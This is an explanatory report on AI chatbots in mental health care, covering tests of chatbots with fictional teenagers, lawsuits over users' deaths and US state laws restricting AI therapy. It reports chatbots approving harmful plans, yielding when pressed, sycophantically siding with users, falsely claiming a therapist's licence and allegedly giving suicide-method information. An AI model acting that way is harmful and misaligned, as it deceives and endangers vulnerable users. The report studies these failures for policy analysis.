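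Nine of the ten chatbots approved of a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk to no humans, which accounted for almost half of all approvals. None approved of trying cocaine, and only one approved of taking a knife to school. The chatbots did well when the danger was explicit and worse when they had to infer it. Three supported the girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without recognising that she meant suicide.

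Clark chose the chatbots, wrote the scenarios, pressed for clear answers and praised the chatbots for being supportive, so the 32% rate does not measure how often they give bad advice in ordinary use. The test does show that such failures were easy to produce. Age checks were also ineffective on four services, which asked users to confirm that they were adults but continued the conversation when the "user" gave a much younger age.

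*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, several of Meta's Llama models and some commercial therapy chatbots. The models expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. Some replies encouraged delusions or overlooked hints of suicidal intent. The larger and newer models had these problems too.

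Neither study covers the models on sale in late 2026. The suicide-related tests that Leung and colleagues review also used older models, such as Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Developers may have fixed some of these failures since, but newer models need their own tests, just as Tessa did after its upgrade.

### The lawsuits over users' deaths

A lawsuit's complaint presents one family's case, often with selected extracts from a chat history, and nobody has tested it under cross-examination. But it can describe months of private conversation between a chatbot and a person who later died, which none of these experiments includes.

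Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer and Google in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become intensely attached to a chatbot character, that the chatbot had engaged him in sexual conversations, and that the company had failed to protect him when he spoke of suicide. The companies contested the claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not publish the terms, and the settlement did not establish what caused the death.

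Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about the messages they cite, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous replies in between. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that month, four of them over deaths. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether ChatGPT had caused any of these deaths.

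OpenAI acknowledged outside court in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long conversations. This supports the Raines' general point that a chatbot may behave worse after weeks of use than in a brief test, though it does not prove their case.

### How a long conversation differs from one message

Koko's format ruled out most of what the families describe. Morris and colleagues explained in 2018 that users could not hold extended conversations with each other. Replies were limited to 600 characters, and software checked for abuse and for users in crisis. Recipients in the 2022 test could still have received a bad message, but GPT-3's text reached them only through a volunteer, and there was no continuing conversation in which GPT-3 could have built on that message.

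A companion chatbot can answer the same person at any hour, for months, without anyone else reading the conversation. Each reply can build on the last, so a chatbot that tends to agree has many chances to reinforce a harmful idea. Clark saw this on a small scale within half an hour, as several chatbots raised concerns but then gave in when pressed.

Telling users that they are talking to an AI may do little to reduce its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a Stanford experiment in which researchers recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner stating that it was AI, and others saw a warning about its flattery. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reduce its influence.

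Longer use can also change where people say they would look for help. Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who said they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Participants could choose both. Almost all of the change occurred among people told to discuss personal topics or whatever they liked, rather than impersonal topics. The researchers did not track whether anyone actually confided less in friends or family.

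## What professional bodies advise and what states now restrict

Professional bodies and state legislatures have focused on chatbots that people talk to directly, like those in the lawsuits. Their most common concern is that users could mistake a program for a qualified therapist. Since 2025, a few states have reserved therapy for licensed humans, Utah has allowed mental health chatbots on certain conditions, and a larger number of states have written rules for companion chatbots. These rules are hard to apply when a human helper sends a message that an AI drafted, as Koko's volunteers did.

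### What the professional bodies have asked for

In December 2024 the American Psychological Association wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to express "grave concerns" about "entertainment" chatbots that present themselves as companions or therapists. *SB 903* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the letter. States protect consumers by forbidding unqualified people to call themselves psychologists or physicians, and the association saw a strong legal case for applying the same prohibition to chatbots. Harrison Dupré reported for the technology site Futurism that the letter urged the FTC to investigate whether Character.AI and other chatbot makers were deceiving the public.

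As evidence, the letter cites two lawsuits against Character.AI. Megan Garcia's suit alleged that a chatbot had falsely claimed to be a therapist licensed since 1999. In the other, the parents of an autistic boy in Texas alleged that he had become violent towards them after using the service, and that one of its characters, a fictional psychologist, had suggested to him that he had lost his whole childhood. The association's main point does not depend on proving that a chatbot injured anyone, because a false claim to hold a licence is deceptive even if the user comes to no harm.

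In its story about the request, The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) cited Tessa as an example of the trouble that "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, can cause. Sycophancy is not the obvious explanation, though, because Tessa gave Maxwell dieting advice after a question about support for people with eating disorders.

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) advises people not to use general-purpose chatbots or wellness apps in place of a qualified professional. It attributes the popularity of these products partly to loneliness, a shortage of providers and a health system that discourages providers from accepting insurance. Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, said in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* that psychologists were "not opposed" to building on the technology,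 but that nothing on the market was yet expert or safe enough.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has made similar requests to Congress. It wants chatbots to disclose that they are AI and wants a ban on those that pose as licensed clinicians or that diagnose or treat mental health conditions. The AMA's *AI chatbots and mental health* adds that a chatbot should disclose whether any human oversees it. By contrast, Koko's recipients knew a human was involved but may not have understood what the AI had done.

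### The Illinois act

Illinois has one of the strictest laws. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054), which took effect on 1 August 2025, bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals include psychologists, social workers, counsellors, and marriage and family therapists. The definition leaves out physicians, so read literally it could bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, which the legislature presumably did not intend.

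The act also restricts what licensed professionals may do with AI. They may not let it:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states.

The fourth prohibition may be very broad. Software that flags a suicidal message arguably detects a mental state, so an Illinois clinic could have trouble using a safeguard that California requires of companion chatbots.

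Professionals may still use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for what the act calls "supplementary support", such as keeping notes, analysing anonymised data and finding referrals. They remain fully responsible for the results. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first be told in writing that the professional will use AI and for what purpose, and must then consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

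The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and circumstances. The act does not apply to religious counselling, peer support, or public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. It has no exemption for research, although a later Illinois bill proposed a limited one.

### Nevada, Utah and the companion-chatbot laws

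Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) took effect a month before the Illinois act. It is best known for barring AI providers from stating or implying that their system is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, or that users can get professional mental health care by chatting with it.

Besides restricting claims, Nevada bars providers from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. An app built to deliver therapy would therefore break the law even if it were honestly labelled. Nevada's clinicians may use AI only for administrative tasks and must check the accuracy of any notes it produces. Public schools may not use it to do a counsellor's mental health work. Providers who break the rules on claims or programming face civil penalties of up to $15,000 per violation.

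Utah chose to regulate these products instead of banning them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is an AI before a user first gains access, at the start of a conversation after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. Suppliers may not sell users' health information or messages, and may share them only in limited cases. They also may not use what people type to choose which products to advertise to them. Fines reach $2,500 per violation. The law does not cover chatbots that only give scripted output, so it would probably have applied to the upgraded version of Tessa but not to the original rule-based one.

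The companion-chatbot laws can apply to products that are not presented as therapy. California's definition, for example, covers an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found twelve states with such laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. Common themes across the laws are disclosure, protection for minors, plans for users in crisis, and a ban on posing as a licensed professional.

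New York and California were early examples. Both require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, according to Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*. California's SB 243 also requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. People who suffer actual harm from a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. In September 2026 California added SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits and lets harmed children or their parents sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

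The crisis plans may turn out to matter more than the notices, since labels did not reduce the chatbot's influence in the Stanford experiment.

### How many states have bans

The number of states that ban AI therapy chatbots depends on what counts as a ban. In a November article for Becker's Hospital Review, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, Ruder (2026) listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. In October, Moen, writing for the app company Veisund, counted six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots: Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont.

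The lists share five states. Moen's includes Utah, which permits these chatbots, and omits Colorado and Maine. Moen listed only laws available to read from an official source, so a state missing from that list may still have a law.

Even the five shared states have different laws. According to Moen, Rhode Island copied the Illinois structure almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version that month. Tennessee only bans advertising or representing an AI as a qualified mental health professional, so a company could presumably offer the same chatbot there if it didn't describe it that way.

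Neither list includes California, although its AB 489, enacted in 2025, forbids AI products to imply that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. The lists may omit it because it covers health care in general, not just therapy. "Seven states restrict AI therapy" is a safer claim than "seven states ban it", but it still leaves out Utah and California.

### The vetoed California bill

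California nearly joined the stricter group with SB 903. According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds needed in each house to override a veto, but overrides are rare.

The bill would have stopped companies from advertising psychotherapy through companion chatbots. It would also have required a licensed professional to review and approve several uses of AI, including making therapeutic decisions and screening patients. The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association objected in July that licensing law already prohibited AI psychotherapy, and that the bill would restrict useful screening and scheduling tools. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), partly addressed these objections by expressly allowing AI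 to schedule appointments and to score standard questionnaires for a professional to review.

The committee analysis of SB 903 that legislators had before them describes the lawsuits over Setzer, the Texas boy and Adam Raine in some detail, but does not mention Koko or Tessa.

### The argument over bans

Supporters of bans say companies are selling unqualified products to vulnerable people. The California Psychological Association and the state's family therapists, who co-sponsored SB 903, argued that AI cannot reliably recognise a crisis or the subtle cues that clinicians learn to notice. Clark's test with fictional teenagers gives this claim some support. Patients can also complain about a licensed therapist to a state board, which can discipline the therapist.

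These groups have an interest in the outcome. Nevada's social workers' association, NASW-NV, says in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it "led the charge" for the state's law. A statement quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) lists "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers among the aims of the Illinois act. These interests are a reason to ask whether a ban covers more than safety requires, but they do not make the safety argument wrong. The opponents of SB 903 also included technology and telehealth companies with interests of their own.

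Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could deny its residents a safe and effective new treatment. The evidence doesn't yet show that any of these products is safe and effective, even Therabot, which had a promising trial. Still, the sponsors of SB 903 named Therabot first among the "AI Therapists" they objected to, before products that have much less research. If a rule treats all these products alike, companies have little reason to run trials.

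Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026), a report on a workshop held in June, raises the more practical objection that a law against AI in therapy may push people towards general-purpose chatbots, which are less suited to the task and less regulated. Nevada's law seems especially open to this objection. It bans systems "specifically programmed" for mental health care, so ChatGPT remains available as long as OpenAI does not present it as a source of such care.

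The HAI report gives no figures showing that anyone in Illinois or Nevada has switched to general-purpose chatbots, and many people were using them before any ban. The committee analysis cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents with mental health problems had used a chatbot for psychological support. It also describes how Woebot closed its consumer app, a rule-based therapy chatbot that served about 1.5 million people, in 2025 because of difficulties with federal authorisation and competition from LLMs such as ChatGPT. So specialised products can lose out to general-purpose ones without a state ban, though a ban would probably speed this up.

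The workshop participants agreed more readily on narrower measures: transparency, crisis responses, data protection and parental controls. Unlike a ban on therapy products, these can apply to any chatbot a person uses.

### How the Illinois and Utah laws would apply to Koko

Both laws took effect more than two years after Koko's test, so neither applied to it. The answers below are about how the laws would apply if Koko ran the same test today with users in both states. They are an interpretation of the texts, not a legal ruling.

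The Illinois act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health". Koko aimed to improve people's mental health, so it would probably fall under the act if the act did not exempt peer support. The act defines peer support as services from "individuals with lived experience" of mental health conditions or of recovery from substance use. The services must aim to offer encouragement, understanding and guidance "without clinical intervention".

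Koko's ordinary service fits most of this. Its helpers were other users, but somebody who joined to discuss dating or school might have no experience of a mental health condition. The service fits less well when GPT-3 drafts the replies. The act does not require the helper to write every word, so a volunteer who read a draft, changed it and chose to send it was still plausibly providing the support. But if the volunteer sent the draft untouched after a few seconds, the recipient got very little from an individual with lived experience. GPT-3 has no such experience, and a draft that said "I've been there" would have been false unless it was true of the volunteer.

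The phrase "without clinical intervention" is less of an obstacle. The act does not define it, but a short sympathetic reply hardly seems clinical, whether a person or GPT-3 drafted it. Edited drafts probably still count as peer support, but it is doubtful that unedited ones do. Koko would have had trouble separating the two in advance because volunteers decided for each message whether to edit the draft.

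If Koko is exempt, no part of the act applies, and it would not have to tell recipients about GPT-3 or ask for their agreement. If it is not, Koko would be offering therapy without a licensed professional, which would be unlawful even with informed consent. Neither result addresses the critics' main complaint. The act contains a consent rule they might have liked, under which the kind of general agreement to use a service that Morris relied on does not count as consent. But that rule protects only the clients of licensed professionals whose sessions are recorded or transcribed.

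Utah's law almost certainly would not apply to Koko. A "mental health chatbot" must hold interactive conversations with a user, similar to those a person would have with a therapist, and Koko's recipients had no such conversations with GPT-3. The law also defines generative AI as producing its output "with limited or no human oversight". A hurried glance from an untrained volunteer might count as limited oversight, but the law would still not cover Koko without those conversations. Utah's separate law on AI disclosure to consumers has similar wording about oversight (Gluck, 2025, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*).

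If Utah's mental health law did apply, Koko's note would have come too late, because the law requires telling users about the AI before they can access the chatbot. The law would not have required Koko to go to an institutional review board (IRB). It defines "scientific research development" as research that an IRB has approved, but none of its rules use the term.
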